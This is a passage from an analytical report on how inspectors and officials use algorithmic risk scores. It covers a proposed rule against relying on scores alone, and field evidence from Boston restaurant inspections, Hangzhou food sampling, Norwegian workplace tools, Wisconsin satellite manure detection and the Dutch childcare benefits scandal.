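| UK food hygiene tool | Hygiene rating, order of visits | "Further supporting information" | Nobody named | Nobody named | Not stated |
| SHMI warning | Judging a trust's performance | Further investigation | Nobody named | Nobody named | Not stated |
| St. Louis policy sentence | "Any decision" | Something besides the match | Nobody named | Nobody named | Not stated |
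| Loomis ruling | Prison, severity, supervision | Factors that independently support the sentence | Sentencing judge | Appeal courts | Possible resentencing |
| Detroit settlement | Lineups and arrest warrants | Independent evidence besides match and lineup | Detective | Two supervisors | Court enforcement |

### From arrests to inspections

The police cases matter for inspection because the wording is almost the same and the results are easier to see. An arrest leaves reports, warrants and court hearings, and a defence lawyer has good reason to ask how officers found her client. Scheduling an inspection may leave only a list of addresses, so owners and customers have little to challenge.

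Police also had stronger reasons to follow their rule than most inspectors do, because they need probable cause for an arrest and a mistake can cost a city hundreds of thousands of dollars. If officers still treated matches as enough, a regulator has little reason to expect better results from putting the same sentence in a user guide.

An arrest, though, does far more harm than an inspection. Richardson lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children, while an unnecessary inspection takes an hour or two of a clean restaurant owner's time. Regulators usually need no suspicion to make a routine visit, so requiring Detroit's level of evidence before sending an inspector would be wasteful. The more serious harm in inspection comes from failing to visit a dangerous site, which a strict rule about visits does not prevent.

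The difference also limits what a regulator can borrow from Loomis. A judge must have reasons for a prison sentence, but an officer can find a reason independent of the score to visit almost any food business, such as the time since its last inspection. If a rule required only an independent reason, officers could choose visits entirely by score and add the same reason to every file. Detailed limits are more useful for the decision not to visit, or for any later use of the score in licensing or enforcement.

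### Rewriting a vague ban

Suppose a workplace safety regulator has 1,000 joinery workshops on its list and can inspect 300 this year, leaving the other 700 to wait at least another year. The only sentence about its predictive model in the regulator's manual is "The risk score must not be used in isolation." That wording does not give anyone a specific task.

The first improvement is to name the decision being limited. The regulator accepts using the score to order this year's visits, since an inspector will see each of those workshops anyway. It is more worried about workshops being left off this year's list because of a low score. The revised sentence reads, "An officer may not postpone a workshop's inspection until next year on the score alone."

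Officers need to know what to consult besides the risk score. "All relevant information" would be hard to check, so the regulator sets a minimum: any complaints since the last inspection, reported injuries, and the last inspection report. An officer can consult more, but must consult all three before postponing a visit.

As with the food hygiene tool, some of that information may already be in the score. Complaints, or an inspector's written remark that the owner planned to install a second-hand saw, would be new information if the model leaves them out. The regulator therefore has to give officers a plain-language list of the model's inputs and update it whenever analysts change the model.

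Information that seems new can also depend on the score, as the police lineups did. For example, a colleague may have written "low risk" in the file after looking at the same score. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, proposes removing the algorithm's suggestion and asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence remains. An officer postponing an inspection would remove the low score and ask what other reason there is to think the workshop can wait. If the file contains no other reason, she could telephone the owner with a fixed set of questions about machinery, dust extraction and new staff.

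The officer should write down what she found before the list becomes final. The judge in Loomis could explain the score's effect only once the sentence was already being challenged. A short entry is enough if it gives the source, its date and its effect on the decision. A manager can check "complaint of 4 March about a missing blade guard; owner sent photo of new guard on 11 March" against other records, but can learn nothing from "Reviewed".

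The regulator must then make sure that someone else is appointed to read the entries. English and Welsh police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face-recognition searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces had audited the correct number, while 22 had sent incomplete figures or none. Seven forces had not appointed an auditor, and two of the appointed auditors could not get into the database.

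Finally, the wording doesn't say what happens when an entry is incomplete. Disciplining officers could encourage them to fill in entries without doing the work. It is safer to cancel the decision to leave the workshop out and put it back on this year's list. The regulator would have to keep a few visits free for this.

The full clause might read:

> Officers may use the risk score to set the order of this year's inspections, but they may not postpone a workshop's inspection until next year on the score alone. Before postponing an inspection, the officer must read any complaints since the last inspection, any injury reports and the last inspection report. The officer must base the decision on at least one piece of information that the model did not use and that did not come from the score. If the file has none, the officer must telephone the workshop and ask the standard questions. Before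 the list becomes final, the officer must record the information, its source and date, and how it affected the decision. A manager who did not make these decisions must read 50 entries drawn at random by computer, along with every entry that mentions a complaint, and may put any workshop back on this year's list. If an entry is missing or incomplete, the workshop goes back on this year's list. If more than three of the 50 are incomplete, the manager must check all postponed inspections.

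The numbers in the last two points are choices, and a smaller regulator could use smaller ones. Where postponement would seriously affect a sole trader, the officer's own review of each workshop could count as human involvement under the UK's draft guidance, but the manager's sample would not.

### What precision costs

At the earlier figures of 15 minutes per file and five hours per inspection, reviewing all 700 postponements would take 175 hours, not counting phone calls, and leave the regulator time for 35 fewer of its 300 visits. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous workshops the reviews return to the list, which the regulator cannot know before it tries.

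The regulator could save time by having a computer search the complaint records first. If the search finds complaints about 90 of the 700 workshops, reading those files takes 22.5 hours, the time needed for between four and five visits. The score would then largely settle the other 610 cases, and the regulator should state this in the clause. It could also set a latest date for visiting those workshops and include them in a random draw. I prefer this to a rule requiring 700 reviews that officers have no time to do properly.

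Officers may also respond to a detailed clause by just producing the right paperwork. An officer with 700 entries to complete will soon use a standard phrase for each kind of file, and a reviewer with 50 to read may approve them almost as quickly. Requiring more signatures does not necessarily help. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Detroit's police department says it introduced three independent sign-offs for face recognition after Williams's arrest. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the police chief announced further policies in August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said police had wrongly arrested her too.

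Strict rules can also discourage people from using a tool at all. Detroit police ran 100 face-recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine produced a lead. Searches had already fallen from 136 in 2021, and lawsuits may have made officers cautious before the settlement took effect. A member of the city's police board welcomed the decline, but a regulator with a useful score might not welcome a similar one, because inspectors who find the clause too burdensome could go back to choosing sites by habit and leave even less of a record.

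A fixed list of evidence can also exclude good judgement. An experienced inspector may know that a workshop's new manager ran a safe site elsewhere, but have no document that proves it. The clause lets her use that knowledge if she records where it came from, though a cautious supervisor may still reject it. She can add a workshop to this year's inspection list for any reason, because the restrictions apply only to postponing a visit.

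## How inspectors respond to scores

The clause for joinery workshops guards against officers who trust a low score too much. Inspectors can also ignore a score that would have helped them. That seems to have been the more common mistake in the most detailed field test so far, which studied restaurant inspections in Boston. A regulator has to know which mistake its staff tend to make, because a limit on the use of scores that corrects one can encourage the other.

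### Three lists in Boston

Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, studied a pilot in which a city added restaurants picked by algorithms to those its inspectors had chosen. An early version of the study, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies the city as Boston. Most of the detailed figures below come from a preliminary draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022).

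Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, who each usually covered one neighbourhood for two years. The city wanted them to inspect every restaurant at least twice a year, but they reached only 40%. The head inspector mainly wanted to find the restaurants that posed the highest risk to public health. The city gave each violation 1, 2 or 5 points depending on its severity, with 1 for standing water and 5 for poor refrigeration.

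The pilot ran from 1 February to 25 March 2016. For each two-week period, the city drew up three rankings of the restaurants in a neighbourhood:

- the inspector's own, in the order she intended to visit them;
- one based on each restaurant's average number of violations at past inspections;
- one from a machine learning model that used past inspections and data from Yelp, a review website.

The city combined the top restaurants from all three into one list, shuffled it, and asked the inspector to work down it. It told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants that seemed more likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had picked them.

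The lists contained 1,042 restaurants, far too many for the inspectors, who visited 361. The table covers the 674 restaurants that ranked in the top 20 by at least one method.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Inspected | Share inspected | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Past violations only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
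| Machine learning model only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors were about half as likely to visit a restaurant that only an algorithm had picked as one that only they had picked. When they did visit the algorithm's picks, they found over 50% more violation points than at their own. The size of this difference depends on how the researchers treat restaurants that appear on several lists. It is over 70% in the table and about 50% in the 2019 version. In that version, Glaeser and colleagues also report slightly higher inspection rates, at 61% for the inspectors' picks and 31% or 32% for the algorithms'.

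The simple average did about as well as the machine learning model. The samples were too small to rule out a sizeable difference, but a city could have gotten most of the benefit by calculating the average in a spreadsheet.

During the pilot, the inspectors' choices led them to miss fewer violation points than these gaps suggest. They made 228 visits to restaurants that only one method had picked and found about 1,830 violation points. If they had visited the same proportion of each list, they would have found about 2,020, or 10% more. The gain would have been larger if the city had filled the lists entirely with the algorithms' picks.

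Both estimates assume that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited from the same list. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had not simply taken the algorithms' top picks, but inspectors may still have recognised the worst restaurants on the list. If they did, their own judgment contributed to the results, and the algorithms alone would have done less well.

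She also knew which restaurants had been added to her own list, and the city had told her that these were more likely to have violations, so she may have searched them harder. These problems make the size of the algorithms' advantage uncertain, but they do not change how rarely inspectors followed the recommendations.

### Whether the inspectors' choices served other goals

Inspectors might reasonably skip a restaurant with many expected violations if another visit serves the city better. After the pilot, the reason they gave most often for not following the list was that it ignored distance. They had tried to visit nearby restaurants while giving priority to the ones they thought most likely to have violations.

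The records give little support to this explanation. An unvisited restaurant picked by an algorithm was often closer to the inspector than the one they travelled to next. Inspectors also didn't clearly favour overdue restaurants. The restaurants they picked had last been inspected 181 days earlier on average, compared with 165 and 153 days for the two algorithms' picks, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The algorithms' picks also had slightly more violations at every level of severity.

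Kim and colleagues are more cautious about this in the published article than in the draft. They accept that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to consider other goals, but find that the overrides did not improve outcomes overall. An inspector may care about distance and still take a poor route. If she plans her day as she goes, she may choose a convenient next stop without noticing that another restaurant on the list is closer.

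The study could test only goals that can be detected in the data. An inspector who skipped a restaurant because it was closed for repairs, or because she had walked past it the week before and seen a clean kitchen, would appear to have ignored good advice. Some departments also value discretion for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Two of those interviewed for the draft said discretion helped prevent burnout.

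### Why inspectors preferred their own picks

Algorithm aversion, some people's tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, is a weak explanation here because the city had not mentioned an algorithm and inspectors reportedly liked the idea of using data. The researchers suggested aversion as a possible reason in the 2019 version, but by 2022 they considered it less likely.

They also doubt that inspectors were protecting owners they knew. Inspectors changed neighbourhoods every two years and often failed to visit a restaurant twice a year, which left little time to form friendships.

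A simpler explanation is that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones. The restaurants that only inspectors picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for the machine learning model's picks and 3.2 years for those picked using the simple average. About 10% belonged to chains, compared with none of the model's picks and 4% of the simple average picks. Most of the other differences were small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

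If the explanation is right, changing the label on the list would not have helped much. An inspector who believes that old seafood restaurants are the dirty ones will doubt a list of new cafés whether it comes from a computer or a colleague. Inspection results from the cafés might change her mind, but she would have to visit them first.

Leaving the choice to inspectors, as Boston did, is common. All 55 inspection departments that Kim and colleagues interviewed gave inspectors considerable authority over whom to visit. Of the 29 departments covered in the 2022 draft, seven had used data-driven methods to guide inspections, and those that had tried more sophisticated methods had all gone back to simpler ones.

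One department surveyed its 36 inspectors about its algorithm's recommendations. Of these, 39% never used the recommendations and only four inspectors used them weekly. Most of the others used them monthly, quarterly or when they moved to a new district. Although few inspectors used the recommendations often, only 6% said the recommendations were not useful.

Boston continued to explore targeting for a few years, then returned to a system based on complaints and the required number of inspections.

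### Food sampling in Hangzhou

Officials in China used a score much more than Boston's inspectors did, but used it crudely. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with Zhejiang province's food regulator in Hangzhou in October 2024. Officials had to divide 100 batches of food samples among 11 types of site, such as restaurants and markets. They drew up one plan using their own judgement and another using risk scores from a machine learning model. The same team then collected the samples for both plans.

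| Type of site | Risk score | Batches in the officials' plan (failures) | Batches in the score-guided plan (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' markets | 0.99 | 37 (7) | 15 (3) |
| Small grocery stores | 0.92 | 4 (0) | 15 (1) |
| Others | 0.89 | 2 (0) | 15 (3) |
| Small restaurants | 0.86 | 8 (1) | 13 (1) |
| Medium restaurants | 0.73 | 8 (1) | 14 (2) |
| Large restaurants | 0.61 | 4 (0) | 14 (1) |
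| Wholesale markets | 0.18 | 14 (0) | 14 (0) |
| Fresh food stores | 0.04 | 23 (0) | 0 |
| Supermarkets (three sizes) | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100 (9)** | **100 (11)** |

The score-guided plan found 11 failures and the officials' own plan found 9. This difference is too small to show that either plan is better, though Wang and colleagues present it as an improvement. If the batches are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points in favour of the officials' plan to 10 in favour of the score-guided one (p ≈ 0.64). A trial would need about 3,500 batches per plan to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 9% and 11%.

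Officials gave between 13 and 15 batches to every type of site with a score above 0.1 and none to the rest. Wholesale markets, with a score of 0.18, got almost as many as farmers' markets, with 0.99. The officials seem to have treated the score as a yes-or-no answer, which is quicker than working out how many batches to assign for each score. They may also have deliberately spread the batches across many kinds of site, which the trial cannot rule out.

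Following the scores more closely would probably have brought a modest gain, though Wang and colleagues think it would have made much better use of the batches. If officials had divided the 100 batches among the seven types in proportion to their scores, and each type had failed at the rate seen in the score-guided plan, they would have found between 12 and 13 failures.

The scores are also uncertain, because the paper gives two versions of some of them. Farmers' markets score 0.99 in the table of results but 0.89 in the text, and small grocery stores score 0.92 in one and 0.54 in the other. Every type is on the same side of 0.1 in both versions, so the discrepancies don't change the apparent cut-off. But calculations that depend on the exact scores, including the one in the previous paragraph, are only rough.

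Officials relied completely on the score when it was low. They sent nobody to the fresh food stores, which had received 23 batches in their own plan. None of those batches failed, but a true failure rate as high as 14% would be compatible with that result. Supermarkets received no batches in either plan, so nobody tested their low scores. The officials gave too little weight to differences among the high scores and possibly too much to the low ones.

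### Norway's risk groups

Norway's labour inspectorate simplifies the scores before inspectors see them. EU-OSHA's *Budoucí význam dat velkého objemu a strojového učení pro účinnost inspekcí BOZP*, the Czech edition of its paper on big data in workplace inspections, describes a tool that uses logistic regression, trained at first on about 35,000 inspections, to estimate how likely a visit is to reveal serious violations. The tool then places each of the country's roughly 230,000 companies in one of four risk groups, from lowest to highest. Inspectors see a company's group on an internal website and choose which companies to visit.

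When companies are sorted into four risk groups, inspectors don't have to invent their own cut-off. An inspector with 50 companies in the highest-risk group in her area still has to choose among them by other means, such as tip-offs or the type of work they do. The score narrows her choice without ranking every company, which could be useful if the regulator wants her to add her own knowledge.

After about 18 months of testing, EU-OSHA described the tool as remarkably accurate but gave no error rates. The claim is hard to judge because, as with the food hygiene tool, inspectors can see the prediction before the visit and their findings go back into the model. For a doctoral thesis, Flogard tested several machine learning methods for choosing workplaces to inspect and found it hard to predict well even with the best of them.

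EU-OSHA warns against relying blindly on the tool because, like the food hygiene predictions, it mostly reflects how well a business follows the rules, not how dangerous its work is. Norway deals with this by choosing priority industries and groups of workers based on how dangerous the work is, and giving compliance risk a larger role in choosing companies. Inspectors then have less need to adjust in each case for the danger that the score leaves out.

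The Norwegian tool is an example of how a regulator can present risk scores to inspectors. EU-OSHA does not report how often inspectors choose companies from the higher risk groups, so we cannot tell from this example whether they follow the scores.

### Suggestions made during a visit

The Norwegian inspectorate has better evidence on machine-made checklists. Flogard and colleagues used data from nearly 60,000 past inspections to build a tool that suggests what to check at a workplace. It starts with a short checklist for the industry and municipality. As the inspector records what she finds, the tool may suggest another item and show which earlier answer most influenced the suggestion. She can decline, though the researchers encouraged inspectors to accept.

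Seven inspectors volunteered to try the tool between March and October 2022. They used it in 69 inspections and ordinary checklists in another 171. They found an average of 6.0 violations per inspection with the tool, compared with 3.7 without it, an increase of 63%.

Most of that increase came from differences in the kinds of workplace inspected. Inspectors used the tool mainly in hotels and restaurants, where they find many violations anyway, and ordinary checklists mainly in construction. If the ordinary inspections had covered the same mix of industries, they would have found about 5.1 violations on average, and the tool's advantage would have been about 19%.

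Even this smaller advantage is uncertain. In hotels and restaurants, inspectors found 9.0 violations with the tool and 7.5 without it. The paper's margins appear to be standard errors, and if so, the gap could be due to chance. The evidence that the tool chose better checklist items is stronger. In the same industry, 53% of its items revealed a violation, compared with 42% of ordinary ones.

The inspectors mostly liked the tool. They said it led them to violations they would not normally have thought of, and that the probabilities and explanations helped them understand the suggestions. It also required more attention during the visit and created more paperwork afterwards. In construction, where the benefit was smallest, they marked 25% of the items as not relevant and left another 6% unchecked, so they did not treat every item as mandatory.

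The volunteers were probably more open to the tool than their colleagues would be. But a suggestion to check one more thing is also easier to accept than a suggestion to visit a different business. The inspector is already on site and can see within minutes whether the extra check was worthwhile. In Boston, following a suggestion could mean traveling farther and passing over a restaurant the inspector thought was worse.

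Tests on past data had overstated the tool's benefits, suggesting that 32% to 50% of its items would reveal a violation. In the field trial, the figure was 24% after the researchers adjusted for the mix of industries, compared with 17% for ordinary checklists. One possible reason for the overestimate is that the tests did not account for how inspectors would use the tool.

### Experiments on following advice

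Field studies rarely show whether an official would have treated the same advice differently if it had come from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They looked for automation bias and for selective adherence, their term for following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype about a group.

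In the first experiment, 605 participants received the same prediction, some from an algorithm and others from a human expert. They all also received information from another source that should have made them doubt the prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. Participants in that experiment were also more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

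The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants, or the earlier finding of selective adherence may have been partly due to chance.

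The result on automation bias shows only that participants gave the algorithm no more weight than a human expert. They may have given both too much. The wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches show that officials can trust a machine too much.

Selective adherence is harder to notice in an office, because the overall override rate can look healthy. Suppose an officer follows low predicted ratings for Chinese takeaways but overrides them for French bistros, which she assumes are clean. She is using her own judgement, as a ban on sole reliance requires, but it makes the results less fair. Boston had a related problem. According to the 2019 version, both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisines. A manager would have to compare overrides across types of business to see whether officers were correcting such a pattern or adding to it.

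### What leads to over-use or under-use

The studies differ too much to isolate a single cause, but together they suggest that officials follow a score when that is the easiest option.

A heavy workload can therefore make inspectors rely on a score more or less. An officer with 700 files to read saves hours by sorting them by score and accepting the result, while an inspector who drives between sites saves time by ignoring a list that sends her across town. Being well behind their targets did not make Boston's inspectors follow the lists. A regulator that wants inspectors to use a score has to make the recommended visits practical, for example by grouping them by area. If it worries about overuse, it should look first at decisions that an officer can approve with one click.

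Local knowledge makes people more willing to depart from a score, sometimes rightly. One manager told Glaeser and colleagues that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections around the start of the season, when they get busy and fall behind on hygiene. A model without the game schedule would miss this. Some inspectors turned to the recommendations when they moved to a new district, perhaps because they knew less about its restaurants. In the department that surveyed its staff, the newest and the most experienced inspectors used the recommendations less than others did, but these groups were very small.

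The same knowledge can be out of date or wrong, and the inspector cannot always tell. If she believes that older restaurants are dirtier, she will visit more of them, find violations at some and think she was right. A model trained only on the sites that inspectors chose to visit has the same problem.

How the regulator displays a score also affects how inspectors use it. Boston's inspectors saw a shuffled list that did not show which of the added restaurants was most urgent. Hangzhou's officials had exact scores but no rule for turning them into numbers of batches, and apparently made up a cut-off. The Norwegian checklist included a reason for each suggestion, and inspectors said this helped. They also wanted to know why the tool had left certain items out, which is the more important question when a score may lead someone to skip a check or visit.

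None of these studies measured the effect of blame, but it probably matters a great deal. If customers fall ill at a café that nobody had visited, an officer who relied on its low score can say that she followed the regulator's own tool. An officer who moved the café down the list despite a high score has to defend her own judgement. An officer who worries about blame will therefore follow the score even when she thinks it is wrong. After a scandal like the Dutch one, she may instead fear blame for following it.

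Boston's inspectors faced little of this pressure during the pilot, because their lists were so long that everyone had to skip most of the restaurants. They had a practical reason to choose well, since a complaint about a restaurant they had missed would add an urgent inspection to their workload. Even so, they apparently still trusted their own experience over the list.

### What this means for a sole-reliance ban

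Boston's inspectors would easily have complied with a rule against using the algorithms in isolation. They considered distance and their own experience, and they overrode the recommendations most of the time. An auditor who checked only for excessive reliance would have approved of their work, even though they passed over many of the restaurants where the city could have expected the most violations.

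A rule against using scores in isolation guards against over-reliance, but it can also give inspectors an excuse to give them too little weight. An inspector who prefers her usual route can say that the score is only one factor, and the standard wording gives her manager no basis for asking how much weight she gave it. The regulator then pays for a model that changes very little. This does some accidental good if the model is poor or unfair, but if the model is better than the inspectors at finding violations, dirty kitchens stay open longer.

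The Hangzhou trial is a harder case because officials made both mistakes in one plan. A ban on relying on scores alone should have stopped them from dropping fresh food stores without other evidence, but it would not have changed the nearly equal shares they gave to wholesale markets and farmers' markets.

A limit that covers both mistakes would require inspectors to give a reason for skipping a high-scoring site as well as for postponing a visit to a low-scoring one. In Boston, a manager could have checked "too far away" against a map. "I know this place" is harder to check, but a manager can compare what inspectors find at sites they chose for that reason with what they find at sites the score recommended. The bail study in "Checking from the records whether the score decided" examines judges' overrides in a similar way.

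A high override rate is as hard to interpret as a low one, even when a regulator has stated how often it expects officers to disagree with the score, as Wisconsin's corrections department did. A high rate can mean that officers have information the model lacks or that they do not trust it. Boston could interpret its inspectors' responses better than most cities could because it asked inspectors for their own rankings before showing them the algorithms' picks. A council could do the same for a few weeks before introducing a score, at little cost, and keep the rankings to see what changes afterwards.

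A regulator has good reason to let officers overrule a score when they can get useful new information from their desks, as in the Wisconsin desk review described in "Making the limit bind". It should be more cautious about assuming that their judgement will improve the result if they have only a general belief about which businesses are dirty.

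## Making the limit bind

An officer at the joinery regulator could postpone a workshop's inspection because of its low score, then open the complaint file and copy a date from it to complete her entry. The clause's wording cannot prevent this. Measures from training to cutting off access to the score can make it harder, but all of them take time or make the score less useful.

### Why advice is hard to enforce

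The body that issues a risk score often does not employ the people who use it. The Food Standards Agency could write a user guide for its food hygiene tool, but the officers who read the guide worked for councils. A council manager can question an officer who books visits straight from the tool's list, or give the work to someone else, but a national agency can do neither. The agency will usually hear about misuse only if the council reports it, and a council that needs the tool has little reason to report it.

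Even a regulator cannot observe its own officers' reasoning. Two officers can read the same complaint and postpone the same visit, one because the complaint concerned a different address and the other because the score was low, and their records may look identical. The regulator can require steps that leave a record, such as telephoning the owner, but an officer can take every one of them after she has already decided.

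People also use scores outside the system that produced them. Councils could download the food hygiene predictions as a file. Suppose an officer does this in April, deletes the columns she doesn't need and emails the rest to two colleagues. The agency has a record only of her download. In September one of the colleagues plans visits from the file. By then the agency has retrained the model and three of the businesses have new owners. The spreadsheet also lacks the warning that appeared on screen.

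Staff shortages add to the problem. A regulator adopts a score because it has too few inspectors, then needs those inspectors to find time for a second look at the files. A team that loses two of its eight officers will probably cut file reviews before visits, because managers count visits.

A shortage doesn't rule out every kind of review, though. Checking the sites a score has flagged can save time if it prevents wasted trips, as it did in Wisconsin. A mistake is most likely to stay hidden at the sites the score has passed over, although checking those only adds work.

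### Training and display

Training is the easiest measure to introduce. If 40 officers each spend half a day (3.5 hours) on it, the regulator loses 140 hours, enough time for 28 five-hour inspections. The regulator has to repeat the training because some officers leave and others forget what they learned.

General warnings are of limited use, even to officers who remember them. An officer who learns that a model misses a fifth of failing kitchens still cannot tell which ones. Specific facts about the model are more useful, such as that it has no data on the operator's history or that it already counts complaints. Trainers can also show officers local cases where the score was wrong and ask what information would have revealed the mistake.

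A regulator can change what officers see as well as what they know. If the screen sorts businesses by score, it is easiest for officers to work down from the top. Sorting by deadline or area makes them look at other facts, though it may lead them to ignore a useful score, as Boston's inspectors did.

The regulator can also show the score only in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, study algorithms that can recommend either of two options or make no recommendation, which leaves the person to decide alone. They tested several designs in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best design was based on the assumption that people follow advice mainly when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than both participants without advice and the best algorithm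 by itself.

McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found 53 articles comparing people alone, an algorithm alone and people assisted by the algorithm. The assisted people did best in only 16. An inspectorate therefore cannot assume that an officer using a score will outperform both the score alone and an officer working without it.

To copy the selective design, an inspectorate would need to know where its officers go wrong without help, perhaps from rankings like those Boston collected. The experiment's participants also had no backlog and did not have to deal with owners. A simpler option is to make officers record their own priority for a site before they see the score. This takes a minute or two per case and lets the inspectorate see afterwards how often the score changed their minds. It fails if officers enter "medium" every time to unlock the score.

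### A desk review in Wisconsin

Large livestock farms in Wisconsin may not spread liquid manure on any field in February or March, or solid manure on frozen or snow-covered fields, except in emergencies that the state approves. Manure on frozen ground can wash into streams and wells. The state's Department of Natural Resources relies mainly on complaints to find violations and learns of only one or two in a typical year.

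In early 2023, the department tried a model that searched satellite images of the land around permitted farms for signs of spreading (Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*). The model gave each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers sent the department every detection that scored above 0.5 and lay on a field where a large farm had permission to spread at other times of year.

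Staff at the central office reviewed each image and kept the detections they thought were more likely than not to be manure. Summer images of the same fields were particularly useful because a dark shape that was also there in July was probably a shrub, building or road. Regional specialists then followed up on the remaining cases by visiting fields and contacting farmers.

| Stage | Cases | Share of previous stage |
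|---|---|---|
| Detections sent to the department | 533 | |
| Field checks after the desk review | 123 | 23% |
| Manure confirmed | 64 | 52% |
| Clear violations | 11 | 17% |

Among all detections before the desk review, about 35% of those with confidence scores above 0.8 turned out to be manure, compared with fewer than 10% of those between 0.5 and 0.6. But among the detections that passed the review, low-confidence ones were confirmed as often as high-confidence ones.

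Here is an invented example of how a review can do this. Suppose 100 low-confidence detections include 10 real cases of spreading, and 100 high-confidence ones include 35. A reviewer removes 80 false detections from the first group and 30 from the second. That leaves 20 low-confidence detections, 10 of them real, and 70 high-confidence ones, 35 of them real, so half of each group is now real. She could do this without understanding the model, because the summer images gave her information the model had not used.

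An environmental group tested the same model at the same time without a desk review. Its 15 volunteers found manure at 93 of the 284 sites they could see from public roads (33%), compared with the department's 52%. The two sets of detections differed, so the review may not explain the whole gap. The volunteers spent 175 hours on 383 visits, or about 27 minutes each. At that rate, visiting the 410 detections the department did not follow up would have taken another 187 hours, and probably longer for specialists who also had to contact farmers.

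The review may also have discarded real cases. Rothbacher and colleagues counted a detection as false whenever staff screened it out, although the department had not sent anyone to look. The researchers had sent 57 detections to both organisations. The volunteers followed up 24 that the department had not, and found manure at eight. These cases are too few to support an estimate for all 410, and they may not be typical, because the volunteers received the highest-scoring detections in their areas. But a third is enough to justify field checks on a random sample of rejected detections.

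### Why the department still doubted the tool

Of the 64 confirmed cases, 53 were not clear violations. In 27 of them, the specialists heard that someone had spread the manure before 1 February, when it was still legal. Earlier satellite images supported this in at least 18 cases. Most of the others came from farms with fewer than 1,000 "animal units", which the ban does not cover. The images could not show who had spread the manure, and the model's confidence was about the same for legal and illegal cases.

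The 11 violations were far more than complaints would normally have revealed, but staff felt that finding them had taken a lot of work. They doubted the tool was worth using regularly unless it could separate legal from illegal spreading. Some suggested repeating the exercise every three to five years, mainly because it had started useful conversations with farmers about the rules. The environmental group was more enthusiastic because it also wanted to document legal spreading that could pollute water.

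Rothbacher and colleagues searched the January images to test the farmers' claims. If the central office had done this during the desk review, it could have dropped at least 18 of the 123 field checks. Identifying the farm was harder and often depended on local knowledge. One specialist ruled out the only large farm nearby because the manure on the field was solid and that farm produced only liquid manure.

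A regulator that scores restaurants should expect less from a desk review. The Wisconsin model detected events that had already happened, and staff could check its detections against a second picture. A reviewer has no comparable evidence for checking a prediction that a kitchen will fail.

### A Dutch review without reasons

The Dutch tax authority also had people review the cases its risk model selected, but the review did not protect the families involved. From 2013, the authority used the model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials had to review the high-risk applications by hand, but nobody told them why an application had a high score.

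Suppose an official opens one of these files and finds that only a receipt is missing. Without the high score, she might ask the parent to send it. Because she knows the score is high, she may assume that the missing receipt explains it. She cannot discount the effect of nationality on the score because she doesn't know that nationality affected it.

Wisconsin's staff could manage without reasons for the model's scores because they could look at the field. A reviewer with only a file and a score needs the reasons much more, if only to recognise when one is unacceptable. Producing them takes work, especially for a model made of many decision trees, where any short list of reasons is a simplification. A reviewer can also accept a wrong score because the reasons listed for it are plausible.

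Explaining the scores would not have prevented the childcare scandal by itself. Much of the damage came from rules that made parents repay large sums over small errors, and from investigations of whole groups of families. But if officials had seen nationality among the reasons in file after file, some might have objected sooner.

### Who decides, and how hard they look

Even a reviewer with good information has to make an effort to use it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses a mathematical model to study how that effort depends on who has the final say. An organisation gives the decision either to an official or to an AI system. The system identifies the organisation's best option with probability E. The official learns about the options with probability e, which she can raise by working harder. If the one with authority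 learns nothing, any recommendation from the other takes effect.

The official values her own preferred option at 1 and the system's at β, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose her effort costs her e²/2. If she has authority, her expected payoff is

e + (1 − e)βE − e²/2

This is highest when e = 1 − βE. If the system has authority, her work matters only when the system finds nothing, so her payoff is

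βE + (1 − E)e − e²/2

and her best effort falls to e = 1 − E.

For example, with E = 0.6 and β = 0.5, she chooses an effort of 0.7 if she decides and 0.4 if the system does. If the system improves to E = 0.8, the figures fall to 0.6 and 0.2. A better system gives her less reason to look in both cases, but her effort drops more when she has no authority. An officer who must review a list but may not change it is in a similar position to the official without authority, so this result suggests she will not read the files closely.

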